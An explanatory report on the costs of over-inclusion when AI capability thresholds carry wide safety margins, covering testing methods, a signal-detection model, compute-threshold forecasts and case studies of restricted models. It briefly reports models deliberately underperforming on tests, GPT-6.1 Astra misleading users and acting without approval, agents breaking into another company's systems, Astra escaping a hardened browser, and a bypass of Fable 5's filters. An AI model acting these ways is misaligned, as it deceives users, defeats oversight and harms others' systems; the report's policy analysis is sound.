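# The costs of over-inclusion when AI capability thresholds carry wide safety margins

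## What is a capability margin, and when is a model caught wrongly?

Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which an AI developer takes on extra duties before it may train, use or release a model. Such abilities include helping an untrained person make a biological weapon and breaking into a defended computer network without human direction. Companies began to write thresholds into voluntary safety policies in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Lawmakers have followed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and the European Union's Code of Practice, one way to comply with its AI Act, commits signatories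 to define measurable capability tiers for each serious risk.

Any such rule has two levels, which may coincide. The *red line* is the level of capability or risk that a regulator or developer considers unacceptable without strong safeguards. The *trigger level* is the measured capability at which duties begin. A rule-maker who does not fully trust the measurements will set the trigger below the red line, and the distance between them is the *capability margin*. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), for instance, proposes a "yellow line" that gives early warning of the red line, and models below the yellow line would need only basic testing.

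A wider margin reduces *under-inclusion*, the failure to apply a duty to a model that is or becomes dangerous (a false negative). But it increases *over-inclusion*, which is applying the duty to a model that would never cross the red line (a false positive).

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers begin with a threat model, a realistic account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm and what abilities they would need from it. They then run the model on tasks that serve as proxies for those abilities and compare its score with a value they set beforehand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure at Google DeepMind and explains that a low score supports an "inability" argument, that the model cannot do the harm and so needs no safeguards. If the model scores high, the developer can no longer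 make that argument and has to show that its safeguards hold up under attack.

In cybersecurity, the tasks are often capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, or simulated company networks that take dozens of steps to penetrate. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, duties begin when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cybersecurity challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

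Nobody can test a biological attack directly, so researchers run human uplift studies, which Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Some participants draft an attack plan using only the internet, others use the internet and the model, and experts grade the plans for accuracy and completeness. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' grades.

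### Why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring that ability out. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). *Unelicited gain* is ability that the test did not show but that the model has, or that someone can add with few resources. Shah and colleagues point out that an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. The attacker also comes later and may have tools that did not exist at the time of the test. Raman and colleagues add that a model able to recognise a test might underperform on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the EU's Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation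 and to match the capabilities of likely misusers.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured one part of this gain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On some tests, they gave recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI hundreds of times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as published tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

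On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the average score rose by 11.9 percentage points when the token budget increased from 64,000 to 5 million. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The spread between models was nearly as large as these gains, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, the score rose by 0.3 points when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The cyber results matter most for thresholds. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study establishes only a lower bound on what they can do.

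McFadyen and colleagues credit a model with its best answer so far, so its score can only stay level or rise as it uses more tokens. A score at a small token budget is therefore a lower bound on the score at any larger one. This scoring is generous when a user could not tell which of many answers was right, and solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or the last answer. It seems fair for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

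However, the bound applies to performance on the tasks, not to harm. METR warns in its template that benchmark scores don't map clearly to capacity for real-world harm. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models now pass most of the quick biology tests, but that passing them is not strong evidence of high risk. So a score can understate what a model can do on the test while overstating how dangerous it is, and a wider margin corrects the first error but makes the second worse.

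### The forms a margin takes

In METR's template, the margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and safeguards that attackers may get around. Rule-makers have expressed the margin in quite different units.

The simplest kind of margin is a threshold set at a lower test score. Raman and colleagues recommend treating a model as an intolerable risk once it raises an attacker's chance of success, or the accuracy of an attack plan, by 25 percentage points. They deliberately set this threshold at a "substantial" level of risk, below a "severe" one. They also suggest a statistical margin, in which the developer compares the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. This margin depends on the size of the study. In an invented example, a trial finds an uplift of 15 percentage points, give or take 12. The upper end is 27, so the model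 exceeds the threshold. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the uncertainty. If the average stayed the same, the upper end would fall to about 21 and the model would pass. Raman and colleagues therefore treat a confidence interval that overlaps the threshold as a reason to run a larger study.

A margin can also be a fraction of expert performance. Anthropic had defined its red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as human expert level, and Raman and colleagues advise staying well below that, for example at halfway. In their worked version, the trigger is B + (E − B)/2, where B is the unaided non-experts' score and E is the experts' score, provided the rise is at least 10 points. If non-experts score 20 and experts score 80, the trigger is 50 and the margin is 30 points.

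They give this advice most strongly for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. Users can fine-tune such a model to add abilities or remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it. A wider margin seems justified for these models, but the choice of one half has weaker support, because Raman and colleagues offer it as an example, in the spirit of "good, not perfect" thresholds, and do not derive it from a measured gain. In the illustration above, the 30-point margin is more than twice the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, and almost all of it would be excess on a test with gains like those on HealthBench. The comparison is rough, because none of these tests measures weapons uplift and extra tokens are only one of the things an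 attacker could add.

Other rules are based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's policy that year required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) or six months of fine-tuning. METR's template suggests lighter checks at every doubling. Under these rules, the margin has to cover any ability a model gains between checks, and a fourfold interval contains two doublings. A developer knows the compute figure before running any test, but it is a poor guide to which dangerous abilities the model has.

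The remaining form of margin has no number. A developer applies safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that the model has the capability. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could say whether they had passed it, so the company applied the safeguards as a precaution. METR's template notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did the same with one of their own models. Under the template, any other model that performs similarly to these on biology benchmarks counts as having reached the tier unless later evidence indicates otherwise. The width of such a margin depends on the state of the science. Anthropic says that its more thorough studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The margin can therefore widen without anyone deciding to widen it.

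### Which catches are mistakes

The complaint that a rule has caught a harmless model can mean several things, and only some of them are over-inclusion.

The first case is a model that would never cross the red line, whatever tools or training people added to it. Catching such a model is over-inclusion in the full sense. But that condition is harder to meet for some releases than for others. A company that serves a model from its own computers controls what users can add and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. For an open-weight model, the condition has to hold whatever anyone does with any copy. The same parameters could therefore be harmless on a company's servers but not as a download.

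If a model is below the red line today but crosses it in eight months, once better tools arrive, the rule has caught it early. This is not over-inclusion, and the cost to count is that of meeting the duties in the months before the model crosses. If the model never crosses but its successor does, the earlier model counts as wrongly caught, because the definition applies to each model separately. But some of the spending on the earlier model carries over, since a filter or security system built for it is already in place when the successor needs it. Attributing all of that spending to over-inclusion therefore overstates the cost.

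A model that is over the red line but does no harm because its safeguards work is not a case of over-inclusion either. The red line marks what is unacceptable *without* strong safeguards, and the absence of harm is the result the duty was meant to produce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes an "enabling capability" threshold, which shows that a model may need further safeguards, from an acceptable-deployment threshold, which determines whether the safeguards are good enough. A regulator who banned a well-protected model would be making a mistake at the deployment step, and narrowing the capability margin would not fix it. Raman and colleagues, however, hold that virtually all current guardrails are unreliable and that some thresholds should ignore them.

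Companies set their thresholds differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording on cyberattacks and find that Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. A model can therefore exceed OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Whether it was caught wrongly depends on which red line the critic uses.

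A count of wrongly caught models also means little until the person counting has named the baseline for measuring risk. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If the red line refers to marginal risk, it moves as other developers release stronger models, so a model that would have been over it one year may be under it the next. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose rivals are less strict, while a moving one allows "risk creep".

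### The cost identity

Once the mistaken catches are separated from the rest, their cost follows from a simple identity:

total over-inclusion cost = number of models wrongly caught × cost of the duty triggered

The cost of the duty includes what the developer pays and what users and other developers lose. Where models face different duties, the total is the sum of the costs for each model. The width of the margin affects only the number of models. The cost per model depends on what the rule requires, which varies enormously. The requirements in METR's template range from light automated tests, through identity checks on users and thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards, to not releasing the weights at all.

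Whether a margin is too wide depends on what it triggers. In a hypothetical case, a rule that wrongly catches 40 models and requires $50,000 of paperwork for each costs $2 million, while a rule that wrongly catches one model and blocks a release worth $200 million costs a hundred times as much. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AI programme, applies this logic by recommending a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would pause the work.

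The *error-cost ratio*, which governs where a trigger should sit, also depends on the duty the trigger imposes. It is the cost of one missed dangerous model divided by the cost of one wrongly caught harmless model, and the second cost is the cost of the duty. The ratio is therefore not a fixed fact about AI risk, though people sometimes speak of it as one. For the same danger, it is very high when the duty is to fill in a form and far lower when the duty is a ban on release.

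## How does the width of the margin decide which models are caught?

The number of models that a rule catches wrongly depends on how many harmless models score between the trigger level and the red line. Lowering the trigger a little catches almost no additional models if most of the field scores far below it, but may catch dozens if many ordinary models score just below it. To estimate over-inclusion, regulators therefore need to know how models' scores are distributed as well as how wide the margin is.

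Signal detection theory, a method for deciding whether a noisy measurement contains a real signal, describes the trade-off exactly. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses it to ask when a government should stop an AI innovation that may be harmful. The same mathematics applies to a regulator sorting many AI models with one test.

### Two overlapping groups of scores

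Suppose every model is either safe or dangerous, and the regulator sees only its test score. Safe models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, because models differ and the test is imprecise. The two curves overlap, so a model that scores 50 could belong to either group.

The regulator picks a cutoff and imposes the duty on every model above it. The share of safe models above the cutoff is the *false-positive rate*, and the share of dangerous models below it is the *false-negative rate*. At a cutoff of 50, both are 16%. Lowering the cutoff reduces the false-negative rate but raises the false-positive rate. As long as the curves overlap, no cutoff brings both rates to zero.

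How much the scores of safe and dangerous models overlap depends on d, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d is 20/10, or 2, so a randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. This rises to 98% at d = 3 and falls to 50%, the same as chance, at d = 0.

### The best cutoff

The best cutoff is the one with the lowest expected cost from both kinds of error. Imagine lowering it by a tiny amount. The regulator catches a few more safe models, each at a cost C_FP (the cost of a false positive), and a few more dangerous ones, each of which saves C_FN (the cost of a false negative). It pays to keep lowering the cutoff until the extra cost equals the extra saving:

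P_safe × C_FP × (height of the safe curve) = P_dangerous × C_FN × (height of the dangerous curve)

P_safe and P_dangerous are the proportions of safe and dangerous models in the field. Now measure scores in standard deviations from the safe average. For two bell curves of equal width, the dangerous curve's height divided by the safe curve's height at a score x is e raised to the power (dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the cutoff:

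x* = (1/d) [ln(C_FP/C_FN) + ln(P_safe/P_dangerous) + d²/2]

A higher error-cost ratio, C_FN/C_FP, lowers the cutoff. If dangerous models are rare, the second term is large and raises the cutoff. When these two terms cancel, the cutoff falls halfway between the two averages.

The table assumes 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and shows the best cutoff at three error-cost ratios. The last row shows the best cutoff with a better test, whose standard deviation is 6.7 points instead of 10.

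| Error-cost ratio | d | Best cutoff (score) | Safe models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 53 | 9% (about 9 of 95) | 25% |
| 100 | 2 | 42 | 43% (about 41) | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 30 | 84% (about 80) | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3 | 46 | 17% (about 16) | 2% |

A model with only two groups has no red line, but the average dangerous score of 60 can stand in for it. The margins in the first three rows are then about 7, 18 and 30 points. Each tenfold rise in the ratio widens the margin by 11.5 points, but the second rise adds much less safety than the first. In the first, the regulator catches 32 more safe models and about one more dangerous model. In the second, it catches 38 more safe models and reduces the expected number of missed dangerous models by only 0.16, or roughly 240 safe models per dangerous one. A regulator should accept that trade-off if it believes the ratio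 is 1,000, but not if it believes the ratio is 100.

At a ratio of 100, the better test cuts the number of safe models caught from about 41 to 16 and also misses fewer dangerous ones. If one wrongly caught model counts as 1 unit of loss, the expected loss from all errors falls from about 58 units to 26. Measurement quality matters as much as caution here, and it is the only factor in the table that reduces both kinds of error.

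Unelicited gain does damage when it differs between models. If every model could do 10 points better than the test shows, the regulator could lower the cutoff by 10 points and catch exactly the models it would have caught with perfect elicitation. Suppose instead that the gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of everything else. The total scatter then rises to 14 points, d falls to 1.4, and at a ratio of 100 the best cutoff catches 68% of safe models instead of 43%. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured differed widely between tests, but d depends on how much gains vary between models on the same test. A developer could reduce that variation by eliciting every model equally hard.

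The proportion of dangerous models matters about as much as the quality of the test. If 1 in 100 models is dangerous, rather than 5 in 100, the best cutoff at a ratio of 100 and d = 2 catches 16% of safe models, nearly the same share as with the better test. Nobody knows this proportion for real models, so two regulators who agree about everything else could reasonably set very different margins.

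### When the test stops mattering

At a ratio of 10,000, the best cutoff in the example catches 98% of safe models, so the regulator might as well skip the test and apply the duty to every model. Kaivanto calls this a corner solution and uses it to interpret the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. At the opposite corner, where wrongly stopping a model is far worse than missing a danger, the regulator lets every model through. Testing is still worthwhile between the two corners.

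How extreme the ratio must be to justify catching every model or none depends on the test. If the test is useless (d = 0), the regulator should always do one or the other. In the example, which has 19 safe models for each dangerous one, it should catch every model if the ratio is above 19 and none if it is below. Two people who distrust the tests and disagree modestly about the ratio can therefore end up at opposite extremes if their estimates fall on either side of 19, which may partly explain why arguments about AI regulation become heated.

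Kaivanto also ties the harm from each error to a specific intervention, so one test can support several triggers. If missing a model is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary notification but only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary ban on release, the notification trigger belongs at 30 points and the release trigger at 53. A wide margin for notification therefore does not require a wide margin for a release ban.

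### What the simple model leaves out

The example has only two types of model, so one just over the red line is as harmful as one far beyond it. Real models fall along a range, and the dangerous ones a test misses will mostly be only slightly over the line, because the most capable tend to score highest. If harm grows with capability, the example probably overstates the harm from a typical miss.

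Kaivanto assumes for mathematical convenience that both curves have the same width, which may err in the other direction. If some dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately underperform, the dangerous models' scores will have a long tail on the low side. Widening the margin would then catch many safe models without reaching the dangerous ones in the tail.

The formula above also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Kaivanto's full version replaces C_FN with the difference between the cost of missing a dangerous model and the cost of catching it. The second cost is not zero when safeguards are leaky. If the duty prevents only half of the harm, an error-cost ratio of 100 becomes 50, and the best cutoff catches 30% of safe models instead of 43%. Weak safeguards thus justify a narrower margin for that particular duty, although people often cite them as a reason for more caution.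 (They may also justify a stronger duty, with its own ratio and its own trigger.)

All of this takes the error costs as given, and Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly identify them for general-purpose models.

### Counting real models

Nobody publishes scores for the whole field on a single dangerous-capability test, so no real figures correspond to the percentages in the example. Training compute is the nearest substitute. Outsiders can estimate it for many models, and laws already use it. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. If 10²⁶ stood for the red line and 10²⁵ for the trigger, the margin would be tenfold.

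*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above each level, from which we can estimate how many lie in between. It projects the total compute that developers will use for training and divides it among models of different sizes, following past patterns. These are its starting counts and median forecasts.

| Date | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Models in the tenfold margin |
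|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 | about 28 |
| End of 2026 | 77 | 24 | 53 |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 | 84 |

In April 2025, the tenfold margin multiplied the number of models caught by 15. By the end of 2028, the margin would only double the number caught. The ratio shrinks because 10²⁶ was close to the frontier in 2025, so almost every large model was just below it, and the frontier has been moving past it since. But the number of models inside the margin triples over the same period, and total cost depends on that number, so the total cost is probably rising even though the ratio is shrinking.

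The forecasts are uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2028 runs from 103 to 306. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, used a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread out below it as they have been since 2010. It forecast around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both assume that training compute will keep growing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

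The number of models caught also depends on how they are counted. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, are a single entry. A law that treated every modified version as a new model would catch more, and one that exempted small companies would catch fewer.

Epoch AI lists by name 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ operations. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list gives only a minimum for December 2026. Another 22 models are probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch's researchers cannot rule out that they exceed it.

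That grey zone exists because many developers keep their compute figures secret and outsiders have to infer them from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so a regulator relying on it would have caught a model under the threshold. Developers know their own figures, so a legal duty to report compute would remove most of this error.

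A threshold can also move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that catches every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which keeps the workload predictable. But a model that was dangerous enough to catch in 2026 may fall outside the rule in 2028 only because larger models have been trained since. That makes sense if the red line is defined by marginal risk, but much less if it is defined by what an attacker can do with the model.

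Exceeding a compute threshold is not evidence that a model is dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds to find models that may warrant notification and closer testing, then using the test results to help choose safeguards. Under that design, most of the 53 models in the margin at the end of 2026 would require only a notification and some evaluations.

### How good a proxy is compute?

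On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had come to drive most of the growth in capability. He added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

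The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. So the disclosure shows that the 10²⁶ threshold misses some highly capable Claude models, but not that it misses every leading one.

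It also casts doubt on the forecasts. If other developers trained as efficiently as Anthropic, fewer than 24 models might exceed 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. But Anthropic believes it is more efficient than its competitors, and most of them do not publish their figures.

Compute has been getting worse as a proxy for capability. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of total compute went to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and Epoch AI thinks compute from that stage was a reasonable guide to capability at the time. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training small models on the output of large ones or rewarding a model for reasoning its way to correct answers.

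Measures of pretraining alone can rank models in the wrong order. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, at 0.876 against 0.902. But according to 机器之心, o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit based on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

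In signal detection terms, compute's d has fallen, though nobody has measured by how much. If it fell to 1 in the example, the best cutoff at a ratio of 100 would catch 88% of safe models, twice the share at d = 2. A regulator who keeps using a proxy as it gets worse, and stays just as worried about misses, has to keep widening the margin.

Anthropic has in effect proposed a wider margin. It described 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported Senate Bill 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold would cover 53 more models at the end of 2026, before any exemptions. Some of these may be as capable as the models above 10²⁶ but trained with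 less compute, so not all 53 should be counted as over-inclusion.

### A margin is also a number of months

Algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI describes as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, makes any fixed compute threshold less protective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this reduction at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a tenfold margin protects against better algorithms for only that long. If a developer also increases its training compute by 4.6 times a year, the trend that Epoch AI assumed in its median forecast, its effective compute grows tenfold in about eight months.

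Capability scores allow a more direct conversion. Ho and colleagues built a statistical scale that combines many benchmarks, so models that never took the same tests can be compared. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this approach, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. Just under twelve months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The gain was about 20 points, or 1.7 points a month. At that rate, a 10-point margin would last about six months, with a range of roughly five to seven and a half months from the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone.

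The rate of progress estimated from released models may be too low. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or 3.5 points a month, according to 机器之心. At that rate, models would cross a 10-point margin in about three months. This estimate rests on a few models from one company, but a rule that covers internal use has to account for how fast internal models improve.

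The conversion helps set a minimum width. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs another four to install stronger safeguards. At 1.7 points a month, its models could gain 12 points between a test they narrowly pass and the day the safeguards are ready, so with a narrower margin they could reach the threshold before then. Faster testing or safeguards built in advance would allow a narrower margin with no loss of safety, while faster progress would require a wider one. Epoch AI finds that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a margin that would have lasted a year at the old rate now lasts little more than six months.

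Measuring the margin in months also shows which models are inside it at a given time. Leading models pass through it on their way to the red line, and models from developers further behind enter it later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability as of October 2026. If that gap holds, a nine-month cyber margin catches the best open-weight models two or three months before the closed leaders reach the red line, and a four-month margin catches them two or three months after.

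## What happened to models that were restricted as a precaution?

The closest real evidence about false positives comes from closed models that developers restricted before they knew whether they needed to. There are few such cases, all from two companies. The developers of the four models below never announced that any of them was harmless. One model was confirmed as dangerous within a month, and another case remains unsettled. The restrictions on the other two are often described as precautions, but the developers had other reasons for them.

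| Model | Restricted from | What the developer knew | Restriction | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon | Filters and tighter security, with no end date | Unsettled, but a successor seems to be over the line |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | It had already found thousands of severe software flaws | Selected partners only | Filtered successor on general release nine weeks later |
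| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Could not rule out critical hacking ability | Parts of development and release delayed | OpenAI confirmed the ability 25 days later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | It misled users and acted without approval | October launch called off | Capability was not the issue |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not used on any earlier model. Filters check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, and that it might remove them if it concluded that the model did not.

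The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial reported in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and those with an unfiltered Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That is 2.53 times the control score, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. All the participants made critical errors.

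The model's average score was below the threshold. But if the 13 points are a confidence interval, the upper end is 76%, which is about three times the control score and above the threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so even its upper end was only 2.1 times the control score. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its older safeguards. The statistical margin that Raman and colleagues recommend would have classified both models the same way Anthropic did.

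Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters. Anthropic now applies ASL-3 safeguards to any model that matches Opus 4 on automated tests. It reserves the uplift trial, which is the most direct test of risk but expensive, for weaker models that might not need the safeguards.

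This saves money, but any doubt about whether one model needed the restrictions then applies to its successors too. By February 2026, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were all under ASL-3. If Opus 4 was restricted unnecessarily, some of these models may have been too, and the company was not running the trial that could show whether they were.

Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's models probably crossed the capability threshold at some point in the thirteen months between the releases of Opus 4 and Fable 5. Opus 4 may therefore be a case of over-inclusion in the strict sense. But restricting it gave Anthropic about a year of practice with its filters before it clearly needed them, which was one of its stated reasons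 for starting early.

Anthropic has been more willing to answer firmly on a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons that would normally require world-leading experts. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold. No participant in the trial produced a plan that graders considered highly uplifted by the model and that could credibly be carried out.

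The evidence that a model falls below a threshold can be thin, however. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that this finding for a later model, Mythos 5.1, may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic has also changed the threshold's wording from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a change can move a model across the threshold without anyone retesting it.

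### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

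On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused all internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

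Astra's classification was in doubt for 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model was Critical. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

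The capability margin caused only part of the delay. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards.

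The question was answered in 25 days for Astra but not for Opus 4, probably more because cybersecurity is easier to test than biology than because of differences between the companies. Researchers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether the exploit works. Uplift studies in biology produce only graded plans, and experts disagree about what the grades mean. So a precautionary restriction may last weeks in cybersecurity but can continue indefinitely in biology.

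OpenAI had made precautionary ratings before. Its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and in July it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By early August, it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at that level and suspected that Astra was beyond it. So even if the February model was below the High threshold, the safeguards were at most about six months early for the models that followed.

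### Restrictions that had other grounds

Anthropic had little doubt about Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities when it limited the model to selected partners on 7 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic would still have restricted it under a narrower safety margin. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of similar general ability, with filters on biology and cybersecurity.

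OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and the width of a capability margin had no bearing on the decision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without approval (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) also described the October launch as cancelled, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) called it a delay.

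The clearest candidate for an unnecessary restriction is the US export-control order on Fable 5. The United States imposed it three days after the model's launch because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's filters. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

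Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had a stake in this finding. If the finding is right, the bypass added almost no risk, and the public lost 19 days of access for little benefit. But the underlying model was still over the red line, so any mistake was in judging the safeguards.

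### Why working safeguards hide the answer

We should expect nobody to use a restricted model to make a weapon, whether the model is harmless or is dangerous but has safeguards that work. A year without incident therefore doesn't show whether the restriction was necessary.

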